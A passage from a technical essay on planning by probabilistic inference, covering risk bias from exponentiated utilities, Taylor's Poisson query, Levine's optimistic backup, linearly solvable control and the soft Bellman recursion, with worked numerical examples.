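The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so with n factors the action's weight becomes E[U|a]ⁿ. The gamble's probability falls to 1/5 with two factors and to 1/33 (about 3 per cent) with five.

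Muller (1998), in *Simulation Based Optimal Design*, had introduced the same device to find the best design for an experiment. Expected utility in most applications is "very flat over a wide range of designs", so he wanted to concentrate the samples around the best one. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, does this by raising the target distribution to a high power. Muller could not compute expected utility directly, so he instead simulated J experiments for each design and multiplied their utilities. In the physician's problem, multiplying ten utilities would raise the best policy's probability to 61 per cent, with 36 per cent for the runner-up.

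He warned against two shortcuts. Raising a single sampled utility to the power J does not work, because it averages the powers instead of raising the average to the power J. With J = 5, a winning gamble would get a weight of 3,125, and the planner would gamble 99.7 per cent of the time. Averaging the J utilities, without an exponential, gives E[U|a] again, so it does not sharpen the planner's choice.

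*Likelihood-free Simulation-based Optimal Design* (Hainy, Müller and Wagner, 2013) describes 1/J as an annealing temperature and reviews later refinements. A high J can trap the sampler near a design that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so some versions start with a low J and increase it gradually. Muller himself advised raising J only until the sampled designs formed a tight cluster.

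The product is neutral about risk, but it does not follow Taylor's formula. The odds between two actions depend on the ratio of their expected utilities, whereas the formula uses the difference. Adding a constant c to every utility therefore changes the probabilities of the actions. With five factors and c = 1, the gamble's probability rises from 3 to 19 per cent. If c is large, the product can approximate the formula. Taking n = αc factors of U + c gives each action a weight proportional to (1 + E[U|a]/c)^(αc), which approaches exp(αE[U|a]) as c grows. At α = 1, ten factors of U + 10 give the gamble a probability of 38.6 per cent, and a hundred factors of U + 100 give 37.8 per cent, which matches the formula to one decimal place.

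### Taylor's Poisson query

Taylor found a way to get the exact formula without taking a limit. The program draws the number of factors at random from a Poisson distribution, which with mean α gives the count n a probability of e^(−α)αⁿ/n!:

```
a ~ p(a)
n ~ Poisson(α)
repeat n times:  x ~ P(x | a);  factor U(x)
```

For a given n, the average weight is E[U|a]ⁿ, as before. Averaging over n gives

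Σₙ e^(−α) · αⁿ/n! · E[U|a]ⁿ = e^(−α) · exp(αE[U|a]),

because the terms αⁿE[U|a]ⁿ/n! are the Taylor series of the exponential. The constant e^(−α) is the same for every action and cancels. Taylor wrote the program for α = 1; changing the mean of the Poisson distribution covers other values.

Suppose we draw 1,000 samples of each action at α = 1. Every safe sample has a weight of 1, however many factors it has, so their total weight is 1,000. About 368 of the gamble samples have no factors and also have a weight of 1. Another 368 have one factor. About 37 of these win and get a weight of 5, and the rest get 0. About 184 have two factors, and the two or so that win twice get a weight of 25 each. Including the samples with more factors, the gambles' total weight averages 607. The gamble's probability is therefore 607/1,607, or 0.378, which matches the formula.

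Statisticians know this construction as the Poisson estimator. *On nonnegative unbiased estimators* (2013) defines it as a method for turning unbiased estimates of a number into an unbiased estimate of its exponential, and traces it to work on simulating diffusion processes, including a 2005 paper by Beskos and Roberts. It also describes a use for data sets too large to process in full. One can estimate the logarithm of the likelihood from a random subset of the data, but inference needs the likelihood, which is the exponential of that logarithm.

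The estimator is unbiased because the exponential is a sum of powers, and a product of independent samples estimates each power of the inner average without bias. This is consistent with *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016), which proves that general-purpose schemes for nested inference are inherently biased. That proof concerns methods that must work for any function of the inner average.

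Both the product and the Poisson query require the program to redraw everything uncertain for each simulation. In the slot-machine example, the machine is generous with probability 0.1, and a generous machine has an expected payout of 5. If the program draws the machine's type once and then simulates five plays, the weight for playing is 0.1 × 5⁵ = 312.5 and the planner plays 99.7 per cent of the time. If it redraws the type before each play, the weight is 0.5⁵ and the planner plays 3 per cent of the time. With the Poisson query at α = 1, drawing the type only once raises the probability of playing from 37.8 to 85.3 per cent.

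The weighted samples can be poor forecasts even when the distribution over actions is correct. In the Poisson query, a losing gamble has a factor of zero, so the gamble won in every surviving sample that simulated it at all. To get a forecast, a programmer can end the query by drawing another outcome, x ~ P(x|a), with no factor attached. This outcome keeps its true odds, so the gamble wins one time in ten.

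### Uneven weights

Weights with the right average can still be a problem if a few enormous ones supply most of it. A common measure of this unevenness is the relative second moment, the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. It equals 1 when all weights are the same. Hainy and colleagues use a related measure, effective sample size, under which N weighted samples are worth roughly N divided by the relative second moment.

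*A correlated pseudo-marginal approach to doubly intractable problems* (2022) states the identity needed to calculate it. If n has a Poisson distribution with mean α, the average of Aⁿ is exp(α(A − 1)). In the Poisson query, setting A = E[U|a] gives the average weight, and setting A = E[U²|a] gives the average squared weight. The relative second moment for action a is therefore

exp(α(E[U²|a] − 1)) / exp(2α(E[U|a] − 1)) = exp(αE[(U − 1)²|a]).

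For the gamble, E[(U − 1)²|a] is 2.5. At α = 1, the relative second moment is 12.2, and estimating the gamble's weight to within about 10 per cent takes about 1,100 samples of the gamble. The same accuracy takes about 181,000 samples at α = 3 and about 27 million at α = 5.

The number of samples needed also depends on how far utilities lie from 1, even when nothing is uncertain. In the earlier choice between 10 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 20, the certain payment has a relative second moment of exp(81), about 10³⁵. Almost all of its true weight comes from samples with many factors, which a Poisson distribution with mean 1 very rarely produces.

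A planner that takes too few samples tends to miss rare large weights and so undervalue the actions that depend on them. Suppose the prize in the gamble is 50 instead of 5, which gives the gamble an expected utility of 5. With a product of five utilities, the planner should gamble 99.97 per cent of the time. But a gambling sample keeps any weight only if it wins five times in a row, which happens once in 100,000 such samples. In 199 out of 200 runs of 1,000 samples, no gambling sample survives and the planner takes the safe action with apparent certainty. Undersampling therefore makes the planner behave as if it were very cautious, even though the exact query has no risk bias.

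Adding a constant c to every utility leaves the Poisson query's distribution unchanged, because it multiplies every action's weight by exp(αc). But it changes the unevenness, measured by the relative second moment, to exp(αE[(U + c − 1)²|a]). A constant that brings utilities closer to 1 helps, but a planner with negative utilities may need a larger constant to make them all non-negative. For example, the gamble's mirror image has utility 1 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1, so c must be at least 4. With c = 4 and α = 1, its relative second moment is about 2 million.

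The estimators used in statistics avoid much of this by drawing more factors and keeping each one close to 1. Let m(a) be any rough guess at the action's expected utility and λ the average number of draws the programmer can afford:

```
a ~ p(a)
factor exp(α · m(a))
n ~ Poisson(λ)
repeat n times:  x ~ P(x | a);  factor 1 + α · (U(x) − m(a)) / λ
```

The average weight is exactly exp(αE[U|a]), however bad the guess, because the later factors correct any error in the first. Up to a constant, Taylor's query is the case where λ = α and the guess is 1 for every action. The relative second moment is now exp((α²/λ) · E[(U − m(a))²|a]), so a better guess or a larger λ makes the weights more even. *Analysing symbolic data by pseudo-marginal methods* (2024) cites earlier work by Papaspiliopoulos on the additive constant that minimises the variance; in this program, the best choice is m(a) = E[U|a].

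At α = 1, with a guess of 0.5 and an average of ten draws, the relative second moment falls from 12.2 to 1.25 for the gamble and from about 2 million to 1.25 for its mirror image. For the even chance of 0 or 20, a guess of 10 and an average of 100 draws reduce the relative second moment from exp(181) to 2.72. The program still needs a lower bound on utility, because a utility more than λ/α below the guess makes a factor negative, and weights cannot be negative.

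Taking the exponential of a simple average of 100 utilities leaves an error of 0.011 in the logarithm of the gamble's weight, and running the program for longer does not remove it. With 100 draws on average, the refined Poisson query has no bias and a relative second moment of 1.02, and further samples average out the remaining noise. The simple average is easier to write and always gives a positive weight, so it is more practical when an error of that size doesn't matter or when utility has no lower bound.

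### Squashed utilities and random choice

Another commenter proposed to Taylor the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−U)), which avoids both negative and very large weights. In the main example, it gives the safe action a weight of 0.731 and the gamble a weight of 0.549, so the planner gambles 43 per cent of the time.

The safe action comes first here, but the sigmoid has a risk bias of its own. Its curve bends upwards below zero and downwards above it, so the direction of the bias depends on where the utilities lie. When the planner can choose between 10 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 20, it gambles 43 per cent of the time. Subtracting 20 from every utility changes the options to −10 for certain and an even chance of −20 or 0, and the planner then gambles 99.98 per cent of the time. Under Taylor's formula, the subtraction would not change how often the planner gambles.

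Most of these proposals choose actions at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with expected utility. Tolpin and Dobkin object to this method, which they call Boltzmann weighting, because they find its motivation unclear, since a rational agent would take the best action. A common answer is that the randomness represents human error. Tolpin and Dobkin reply that someone who eats scrambled eggs on 60 per cent of mornings and porridge on the rest likes variety, so a model that treats his porridge as a mistake misdescribes his preferences.

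One proposed correction is to state preferences as probabilities from the start. Suppose Alice goes to the first bar 55 per cent of the time when Bob doesn't matter, and would join him 90 per cent of the time if she knew his plans and had no favourite bar. Stochastic conditioning combines these preferences when Bob's plans are uncertain. It averages the logarithm of the probability over Bob's possible choices, then takes the exponential. If Bob goes to the first bar 55 per cent of the time, Alice goes there 60 per cent of the time.

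This averages before exponentiating, as Taylor's formula does, but uses a log-probability in place of utility. Tolpin and Dobkin show that Alice's choices follow a Boltzmann distribution in which meeting Bob is worth log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Their proposal therefore introduces no risk bias, and it changes the interpretation of the randomness more than the calculation.

The objection has more force against a planner that already knows its utilities and is supposed to pursue them. At α = 1, Taylor's formula averages 0.81 in the main example, compared with 1 for always taking the safe action. Taylor attributed the randomness to limited computing power. Abram Demski, who has written about planning by inference on LessWrong, finds that explanation attractive for some kinds of random search. But he doubts it describes how people or AI systems generally search, because an efficient algorithm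 need not make mistakes in these proportions.

### Actions that the prior makes rare

All the corrections so far leave the action prior in place, and Demski gives an example in which this matters more than risk. You need $200 for rent and have $25. You can gamble the $25 for a 1 in 16 chance of getting the $200. You also know tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, so entering them is certain to work. But an agent that picks its actions at random has a one-in-a-million chance of entering those numbers.

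Suppose the prior probability of gambling is 1/2, and every action other than gambling or choosing the winning numbers fails. Conditioning on having the rent gives gambling a weight of 1/2 × 1/16, or about 0.031, and choosing the winning numbers a weight of 0.000001. The planner is therefore more than 31,000 times as likely to gamble as to choose the winning numbers, even though it models both options correctly. Prior bias alone causes this, because conditioning adds no risk bias when utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

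A commenter objected that someone who knows the winning numbers should expect to win if they buy a ticket. Demski answered that this knowledge is in the model of the world, which predicts a win if the agent enters those numbers, and not in the action prior, because entering them takes many small choices. If "enter the winning numbers" were a single action, the conclusion would reverse. With equal priors on it and the gamble, one round of conditioning would favour the winning numbers by 16 to 1. The size of the prior bias therefore depends on how the programmer divides behaviour into actions.

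Demski suggests conditioning on success repeatedly, using each round's distribution over actions as the prior for the next. Each round divides the odds against the gamble by 16, so they fall from about 31,000 to 1 after the first round to 1,950 after the second, 122 after the third and 7.6 after the fourth. The winning numbers have a probability of 68 per cent after the fifth round and 97 per cent after the sixth. The program draws the outcomes afresh in each round. If it kept the same outcome, success would already be certain and the second round would change nothing.

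Repeated conditioning is equivalent to using the product of n utilities, since both weight an action by p(a) · E[U|a]ⁿ. Taylor's formula can also overcome the prior in this example, but only with α above about 14. With either method, a program that samples actions from the prior will still need about a million samples before it tries the winning numbers once, so in practice it also needs a better way to propose actions.

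Repetition removes prior bias whichever factor is used, but the factor determines which action the planner eventually chooses. With exponentiated utility, action a has weight p(a) · exp(nαC(a)) after n rounds, where C(a) is still the certainty equivalent at α. As n grows, the prior loses its influence and the planner settles on the action with the highest certainty equivalent.

Suppose a planner's prior favours the safe payment over the original gamble by nine to one. With the factor exp(U), one round raises the gamble's probability to 39 per cent, two rounds to 79 per cent and five to 99.9 per cent, because repetition strengthens the risk bias until it outweighs the prior. With utility itself as the factor, five rounds reduce the gamble's probability to 0.3 per cent. A programmer who wants to keep the exponential has to divide α by the number of rounds, n, which gives the same weights as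 averaging n utilities inside one exponential.

Demski also describes a way to condition, in effect, an unlimited number of times. It uses a logical inductor, a theoretical procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and improves them over time. The agent predicts what it will do given that it succeeds, then acts on that prediction. As the inductor learns to predict the agent, its distribution over the agent's actions has to be the same before and after conditioning on success. Demski claims, based on another researcher's talk, that this agent ends up maximising expected utility.

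If conditioning leaves the distribution unchanged, then every action with a positive probability must have the same chance of success. Always entering the winning numbers and always gambling both meet this requirement. But always gambling is unstable, because even a one-in-a-million chance of entering the numbers grows about sixteenfold in each of the first rounds. The argument therefore needs something that keeps every action's probability above zero, such as occasional random exploration. Demski quotes the result in his post without proving it, and says that nobody would want to run a logical inductor on a real computer. He adds that the result, if it holds, gives no reason to prefer planning by inference to ordinary maximisation or to avoid it.

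The claim also depends on what the agent conditions on. If it weighted outcomes by exp(αU) instead of conditioning on success, a matching distribution could include only actions with equal certainty equivalents. With exploration, the same reasoning would lead the agent to the action with the highest certainty equivalent, which at α = 1 is the gamble.

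## How the error grows over many steps

At each of T steps, the planner takes an action a in state s, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The utility of a run is its return, the sum of its rewards, so the exponentiated-utility factor splits into one factor per step, which is exp(r) when α = 1. Working backwards from the last step gives the same answer to a query as listing and weighting every possible run, with much less computation.

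### The optimistic backup

Levine works backwards with quantities that he calls backward messages. The message β(s,a) is the average weight that the rest of the run will earn if the planner takes action a in state s. In terms of his optimality variables, it is the probability that every remaining step is optimal. At the last step it is exp(r(s,a)). At each earlier step, two averages give the messages:

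β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) · β(s′)

β(s) = Σₐ p(a|s) · β(s,a)

The first line averages over next states and the second over actions, using the action prior. (The messages also depend on how many steps remain, which the notation leaves out.) Bayes' rule then gives the query's policy:

p(a|s,success) = p(a|s) · β(s,a) / β(s).

Here "success" means that every optimality variable equals 1. Rewards already collected do not affect the choice of action, because they scale the weight of every available action by the same factor.

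Taking logarithms turns the messages into values. With Q(s,a) = log β(s,a) and V(s) = log β(s), the recursion becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ p(a|s) · exp Q(s,a).

The standard tool for planning over time is the Bellman equation, which sets Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] and V(s) to the highest Q(s,a) of any action. Exact inference softens that maximum, which does no harm because the planner does choose its actions. The error comes from Q, where exact inference uses the certainty equivalent of V(s′) instead of its average.

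Levine calls the result optimistic because one very good next state can dominate the calculation, even when other likely next states are terrible. The error accumulates because V(s′) already contains the certainty equivalents of all later steps, and each step back towards the start adds another. His correction holds the dynamics fixed during inference, which restores the plain average of V(s′).

### Dynamics that the planner cannot bring about

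Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of next states in the same way as it changes the probabilities of actions:

p(s′|s,a,success) = p(s′|s,a) · β(s′) / E[β(s′)].

A next state becomes more probable if its message is above average and less probable if it is below average. The query's distribution over runs therefore combines a new policy with new dynamics. The planner can carry out the policy, but the environment still moves according to p(s′|s,a).

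Levine notes that an agent with even a little control over the dynamics would use it to remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes. The query also removes these outcomes from its forecasts.

Assuming that a rare disaster won't happen departs little from the true odds, so the query penalises it only slightly. Suppose a path runs along a cliff for ten steps, with a 1 per cent chance at each step of a fall that reduces reward by 1,000 and ends the run. The penalty for assuming that a step is safe is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so the whole path loses only 0.10 of its value under the query. But the planner actually falls on 9.6 per cent of its trips along the cliff, for an average loss of about 96. If a safe detour reduces reward by 0.5, a planner using the query still takes the cliff path 60 per cent of the time.

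### A chain that needs luck at every step

Suppose the planner makes only one choice, at the start, between a safe chain and a risky chain. The safe chain pays T for certain. The risky chain has T independent transitions, each of which succeeds with probability 0.1, and it pays 5T if they all succeed and nothing otherwise. With T = 1, this is the earlier choice between the safe payment and the gamble. The table gives the results for equal priors and α = 1.

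| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the safe chain | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Expected utility of the risky chain | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| True chance that the risky chain pays | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Chance that it pays in the query's distribution | 0.943 | 0.9955 | 0.9997 |
| Odds on the risky chain under the query | 5.8 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 163 to 1 |
| Odds on the risky chain under Taylor's formula | 0.61 to 1 | 0.15 to 1 | 0.05 to 1 |

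The query favours the risky chain more strongly as that chain gets worse. At T = 10, the query would favour a one-in-ten-billion chance of 50 over a guaranteed 10 by about 24 million to one.

The messages for T = 2 show where this comes from. Success pays 10, so its message is exp(10), or about 22,026, and the message for failure is 1. After one successful transition, the message is 0.1 × 22,026 + 0.9, or about 2,204. Its logarithm is 7.70, but the true expected utility at that point is 1. Before the first transition, the message is 0.1 × 2,204 + 0.9, or about 221. Its logarithm is 5.40, but the true expected utility is 0.1. The query gives the correct value for the safe chain, which is 2.

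The same messages give the distorted dynamics. Under the query, the first transition has a 99.59 per cent chance of success and the second 99.96 per cent, so the chance that both succeed is 99.55 per cent. Each figure is higher than the single gamble's 94.3 per cent because more utility now depends on the transition.

Under the query, adding log 10, or about 2.3 units of utility, to the prize offsets a tenfold fall in the chance of success, however large the prize already is. An expected-utility planner would need the prize to be ten times as large. At T = 3, the query ranks the risky chain above the guaranteed 3 once the prize exceeds 9.86, whereas expected utility does so only once the prize exceeds 3,000.

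The query therefore gives similar odds to a series of small gambles and one long conjunction. Suppose the second option were three separate gambles, each paying 5 with probability 0.1. Their expected utility would be 1.5, a hundred times that of the risky chain at T = 3. Under the query, their odds against the safe chain would be 194 to 1, compared with 163 to 1 for the risky chain.

False confidence also makes a planner less likely to prepare for failure. Suppose a planner committed to the two-step risky chain can buy insurance that costs 0.5 and pays 3 if the chain fails. The insurance adds 2.47 to expected utility, and a planner using Taylor's formula would buy it 92 per cent of the time. A planner using the query would decline it 60 per cent of the time, because the query's distribution gives failure almost no probability.

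### The cost of averaging at every step

A nested query avoids the error in plans of any length, because at every step it averages over next states before applying the exponential. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. With k actions and m outcomes at each step, a plan of T steps has (km)^T branches.

One expectation over the whole run is enough for a single choice, so the chain needs no nested expectations. They become necessary when later actions can depend on what has happened.

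Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve the Bellman equation, avoids the exponential growth in computation when different branches lead to the same states. The earlier example had four actions, three outcomes and ten steps, which gave about 62 billion branches. If those branches pass through only 1,000 distinct states, the planner can compute each state's value once per step, using 10 × 1,000 × 12 = 120,000 terms. For this to work, the planner must observe the state, the next state must depend only on the current state and action, and the return must be a sum of rewards. There must also be few enough states to go through.

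When a state has many parts, there are too many possible states to list. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) includes an example in which M hunters move on a grid of N squares, which gives N^M joint positions. With ten hunters and 400 squares, that is about 10^26.

A planner can sample next states instead of listing them, but the number of branches still grows exponentially with the number of steps. If it draws ten next states for each of four actions, ten steps give about 10^16 branches. As with a single decision, the number of inner samples also has to grow for the error to vanish, and *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* reports that the probabilistic programming systems of 2017 did not ensure this.

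The optimistic messages do not have this problem because each one is an average of products. The program can get an unbiased estimate of a message from a single simulated run by multiplying the factors exp(r) along the way. Rainforth uses the term "nested conditioning" for this pattern, in which the inner query supplies only a weight. The flat query takes little computation because it averages weights rather than values, which also makes it optimistic.

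In the thread under Gooen and Shovelain's post, Taylor described a nested plan that does reduce to a flat one. One of the agent's actions is to defer to a successor that plans in the same way, and the two random choices merge into one. For her formula, the equivalence is close but not exact. If the successor must choose between guaranteed payoffs of 0 and 2 with equal priors, its expected utility at α = 1 is 1.76, while the flat query assigns deferring a value of 1.43. If a chance event separates the two choices, the flat query also gives too much weight to that event's favourable outcomes.

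### When the weights become infinite

When a plan has no fixed end, the average of an exponential utility can be infinite or fail to exist. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, work out when it exists and is finite, assuming finitely many states and actions. Their risk-seeking case has the same form as the query's factor exp(αU), with the return as U.

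With a fixed number of steps, the average is always finite. Without a fixed number, a risk-seeking planner's average is still finite if no reward is positive, because then no weight can exceed 1. If no reward is negative, the best achievable average is finite as long as every policy has a finite average, and only policies that always take the same action in the same state need to be checked. These conditions also keep the query's average finite, because acting at random from the action prior is itself a policy.

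The average weight can become infinite even in a simple process. Suppose a planner collects a reward of 1 at each step, and after each step the run ends with probability 1/2. The expected return is 2. The average weight is the sum of exp(αn)/2ⁿ over all lengths n, which is infinite once α reaches log 2, about 0.69. At α = 1, a planner using the query would rank this process above any guaranteed payment.

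Infinite values also make it impossible to compare policies. Liu and Koenig give a risk-averse example with two methods of trying to reach a goal. Each attempt succeeds half the time, and it has a cost of 1 with the first method and 2 with the second. The planner is certain to reach the goal eventually with either method, and the first is plainly better. But under the utility −(1/2)^w, where w is the return, both have a value of minus infinity.

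When rewards have both signs, the average of 2^w may not converge as the number of steps grows. In another of their examples, the agent ends up in a state where it loses reward at every step, so its expected return is minus infinity, but the average of 2^w alternates between about 2.33 and 2.67. They give a condition that rules this out. For every policy and starting state, either the positive rewards alone must have a finite average exponential utility, or the negative rewards alone must have a finite expected sum. They prove that this condition is enough for policies that use the same rule at every step, and conjecture that it is enough for all policies.

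Whether discounting solves the problem depends on the method. Levine treats a discount γ as a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends after any step. Exact inference can also skew that probability towards higher returns. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.02 per step, the expected return is 2, but the average weight at α = 1 is infinite because 0.99 × exp(0.02) exceeds 1. Shrinking the later rewards instead keeps the total bounded. But Liu and Koenig warn that with exponential utilities the best policy may then have to change over time even when the state does not.

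Subtracting the largest reward from every reward, as Levine does to make exp(r) a probability, also keeps the weights finite. But when runs differ in length, the subtraction penalises each extra step and can change which action the query favours.

### Where conditioning does no harm

If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to only one next state, so conditioning cannot change the transition. The average has only one term, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′). The planner must also know its starting state and every fact that affects the outcome, because conditioning would make it optimistic about any it did not know.

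Conditioning is also harmless when the agent really can change the transition probabilities and its objective includes the right penalty for doing so. Emanuel Todorov introduced a class of such problems in 2006. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes a controller that picks the distribution of the next state directly. The passive dynamics π₀ describe what the system does if left alone. In each state x, the controller incurs a cost c(x) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution it picks and π₀. Without the divergence term, it could jump straight to the state with the lowest c(x).

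Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Todorov's result is that

z(x) = exp(−c(x)) · Σ_x′ π₀(x′|x) · z(x′),

and the best distribution to pick is proportional to π₀(x′|x) · z(x′). These are the backward message and the distorted dynamics from before, with −c as the reward. The equation is linear in z, so it is much easier to solve than the usual Bellman equation.

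In the two-step risky chain, an agent with this power would raise the chances of success to 99.59 and 99.96 per cent, for a total penalty of 4.56. Its average payoff would be 9.96, or 5.40 after the penalty, so it would be right to prefer the risky chain to a guaranteed 2. The query computes the same 5.40, but its penalty is for changing beliefs, which leaves the actual chances of success the same.

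Choosing transitions can have an ordinary interpretation. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that the chosen distribution can be either the agent's own dynamics or a random policy over deterministic actions. In a grid world, for example, the passive dynamics can be a random walk, which prevents the agent from jumping to a distant goal.

Kappen's hunters move in this way. Each can catch a hare alone for a reward of 2, but it takes two to catch a stag, for a reward of 10. In a small version with two hunters, each went for a hare when the penalty on control was high, and they met at the stag when it was low. Inferring that both will reach the stag is harmless, because each hunter controls its own moves. Kappen and colleagues show that the control problem and the inference problem are identical in such cases, so approximate inference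 can handle groups too large for exact calculation. They used approximate inference with ten hunters on 400 squares, though the algorithm sometimes failed to converge when the penalty was very low.

The equivalence also holds for continuous motion if the control pushes the system through the same channels as the noise and the cost of a push u is proportional to u²/ν, where ν is the variance of the noise. Shifting the average of normally distributed noise by u produces a divergence proportional to the same quantity, so the agent can steer to bring about what the inference attributes to luck. The equivalence fails if, for example, wind can push a boat in a direction that its motor cannot.

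The planner must also weight the divergence by the true control cost. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) writes the reward as R(s) minus λ times the divergence, so λ corresponds to 1/α. If the true control cost is twice the λ that the planner uses, the planner will rely on more control than the true cost justifies. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that many control problems fall outside their class because no choice of passive dynamics makes the actual control cost a divergence. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) lists direct choice of the transition probabilities as one of the framework's assumptions.

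Dvijotham and Todorov also describe a controller that is risk-seeking about the remaining noise. Its problem is equivalent to a cooperative game in which a partner sees the controller's choice and then picks the transitions, with a penalty for departing from that choice. Conditioning on success when outcomes really do depend on chance amounts to planning as if the controller had this partner.

In one experiment, a point mass moved under gravity and noise over two hills, and its cost was lowest near the peaks. One hill was slightly taller. The other was broader, so a small disturbance there was less likely to send the mass downhill. The risk-seeking controller favoured the taller hill, the risk-averse controller favoured the broader one, and the neutral controller spent almost equal time on each.

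### Comparing inferred runs with simulated runs

A programmer can check a multi-step planner by comparing what it infers with what happens when it acts. She runs the query and uses the weighted samples to estimate the average return and how often each state and action leads to each next state. She then runs the inferred policy in the same model, drawing every transition from p(s′|s,a) with no factors, and records the same figures. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, the figures from the two runs should agree up to sampling error.

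In the two-step chain at α = 1, the query takes the risky chain 96.8 per cent of the time and infers an average return of 9.70. Simulated runs of the same policy average 0.16, compared with 1.05 for choosing at random. The inferred return is too high because nearly every transition succeeds in the query's inferred runs, but only one in ten succeeds in simulation. Twenty simulated runs of the risky chain are enough to expose this error, because there is about a four-in-five chance that none of them succeeds.

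Comparing transitions is more informative than comparing returns, because errors in different parts of a plan can cancel in the total. It also shows which chance events the planner is relying on. If the program computes exact messages, the ratio β(s′)/E[β(s′)] gives the distortion of each transition without simulation. A ratio far above 1 means the planner greatly overestimates the event's probability, and a ratio near 0 means it almost ignores the event.

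A query with too few samples can pass a test by chance. At T = 3, about 500 of 1,000 samples take the risky chain. In 61 per cent of runs, none of these succeeds, so the query picks the safe chain with probability 0.95 and its forecasts look accurate. With many more samples, it would switch to the risky chain.

A mismatch does not always mean that the planner has chosen badly. The weighted samples from Taylor's Poisson query contain too many wins, but its action probabilities are correct. To check the choice itself, the programmer can simulate each opening action separately and rank the actions by average return. In the two-step example, the average return is about 2 for the safe chain and 0.1 for the risky one, the reverse of the query's ranking. For problems of Todorov's kind, the simulation must let the agent set the transitions and must subtract the penalty for doing so.

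## Holding the environment's dynamics fixed during inference

The optimistic backup arises because inference adjusts the dynamics as well as the actions. Levine corrects this with a form of variational inference, which searches a permitted family of distributions for the one closest to a target. The target is the query's distribution over whole runs. The permitted distributions keep the true starting state and dynamics and vary only the action probabilities, so they are exactly the distributions that an agent could produce by acting.

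### From a divergence to an objective

The target is the query's distribution over runs,

p*(run) = (1/Z) · p(s₁) · Π p(a|s) · p(s′|s,a) · exp(αr(s,a)),

where the product covers every step and Z is the total weight of all runs. A permitted distribution replaces the action prior with a policy π and has no reward factors:

q(run) = p(s₁) · Π π(a|s) · p(s′|s,a).

Levine measures the distance between them by KL(q‖p*), the average of log(q/p*) over runs drawn from q. The starting state and the dynamics have the same probabilities in both expressions, so they cancel:

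KL(q‖p*) = log Z − E_q[ Σ ( αr(s,a) − log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) ) ].

The policy has no effect on Z. Dividing the rest by α, we find that the closest permitted distribution is the one that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ r(s,a) ] − (1/α) · E[ Σ KL(π(·|s)‖p(·|s)) ].

The first term is the expected return under the true dynamics. The second is a penalty for departing from the action prior. If the prior is uniform over k actions, the penalty at each step is (log k − H)/α, where H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and log k when it takes all k equally often. Since log k is constant, the planner maximises expected return plus 1/α times entropy, which is why researchers call the approach maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

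### A single decision

For one decision, the objective is Σ π(a) · E[U|a] − KL(π‖p)/α. It has the same form as the identity behind the certainty equivalent, with the policy now in the place of the belief about outcomes. The same substitution gives the maximum at

π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(αE[U|a]),

which is exactly Taylor's formula. In the choice between a safe payment of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 5, the planner gambles 37.8 per cent of the time at α = 1.

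The closest permitted distribution gambles much less often than its target, which gambles 85.3 per cent of the time. This is because gambles win 94.3 per cent of the time in the target but only 10 per cent of the time in any permitted distribution. That mismatch adds 2.26 to the divergence for every unit of probability on the gamble. A policy that gambled as often as the target would have a divergence of 1.92, compared with 1.44 for Taylor's formula.

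Fixing the dynamics is not enough by itself, because the result also depends on the direction of the divergence. If Levine had minimised KL(p*‖q), the average of log(p*/q) over runs drawn from the query's distribution p*, the best policy would copy the query's action probabilities and the planner would again gamble 85.3 per cent of the time.

People usually restrict the family of distributions in variational inference to save computation, and accept some loss of accuracy. Here they restrict it to get a better plan than exact inference gives. Levine finds it "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" that this fix departs from plain inference in a graphical model.

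### The soft Bellman recursion

For a plan of many steps, we start at the end. The last step is a single decision with known rewards, so the best policy there is proportional to p(a|s) · exp(αr(s,a)). Substituting it into the objective gives the value of reaching state s, after the penalty:

V(s) = (1/α) · log Σₐ p(a|s) · exp(αr(s,a)).

At the step before, action a earns r(s,a) and then leads to a random next state. The policy cannot change that state's probabilities, so the action contributes the plain average of V(s′). The planner faces another single decision, with r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] in place of the last reward. Repeating the argument back to the start gives

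Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/α) · log Σₐ p(a|s) · exp(αQ(s,a))

π(a|s) = p(a|s) · exp(α(Q(s,a) − V(s))).

Levine sets α = 1 and leaves out the uniform prior, so the second line becomes V = log Σ exp Q. His recursion differs from the optimistic one only in the first line, where E[V(s′)] replaces log E[exp V(s′)].

In the two-step example, the recursion gives each chain its true expected utility, 0.1 for the risky chain and 2 for the safe one. The planner therefore takes the risky chain with probability exp(0.1)/(exp(0.1) + exp(2)) = 0.13, down from 0.97 under the query. Its average return rises from 0.16 to 1.75. With three steps, the probability falls to 0.05, whereas under the query it rises to 0.99. The planner on the cliff path now values the cliff at about −96 and the detour at −0.5, so it practically always takes the detour.

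The planner's forecasts also improve, because its distribution over runs uses the true dynamics, so inferred runs match simulated ones. The planner can still be somewhat optimistic if it has to estimate E[V(s′)] from a few samples, because errors in the estimate inflate V, just as they inflated an action's weight in the single decision.

### The effect of the entropy term

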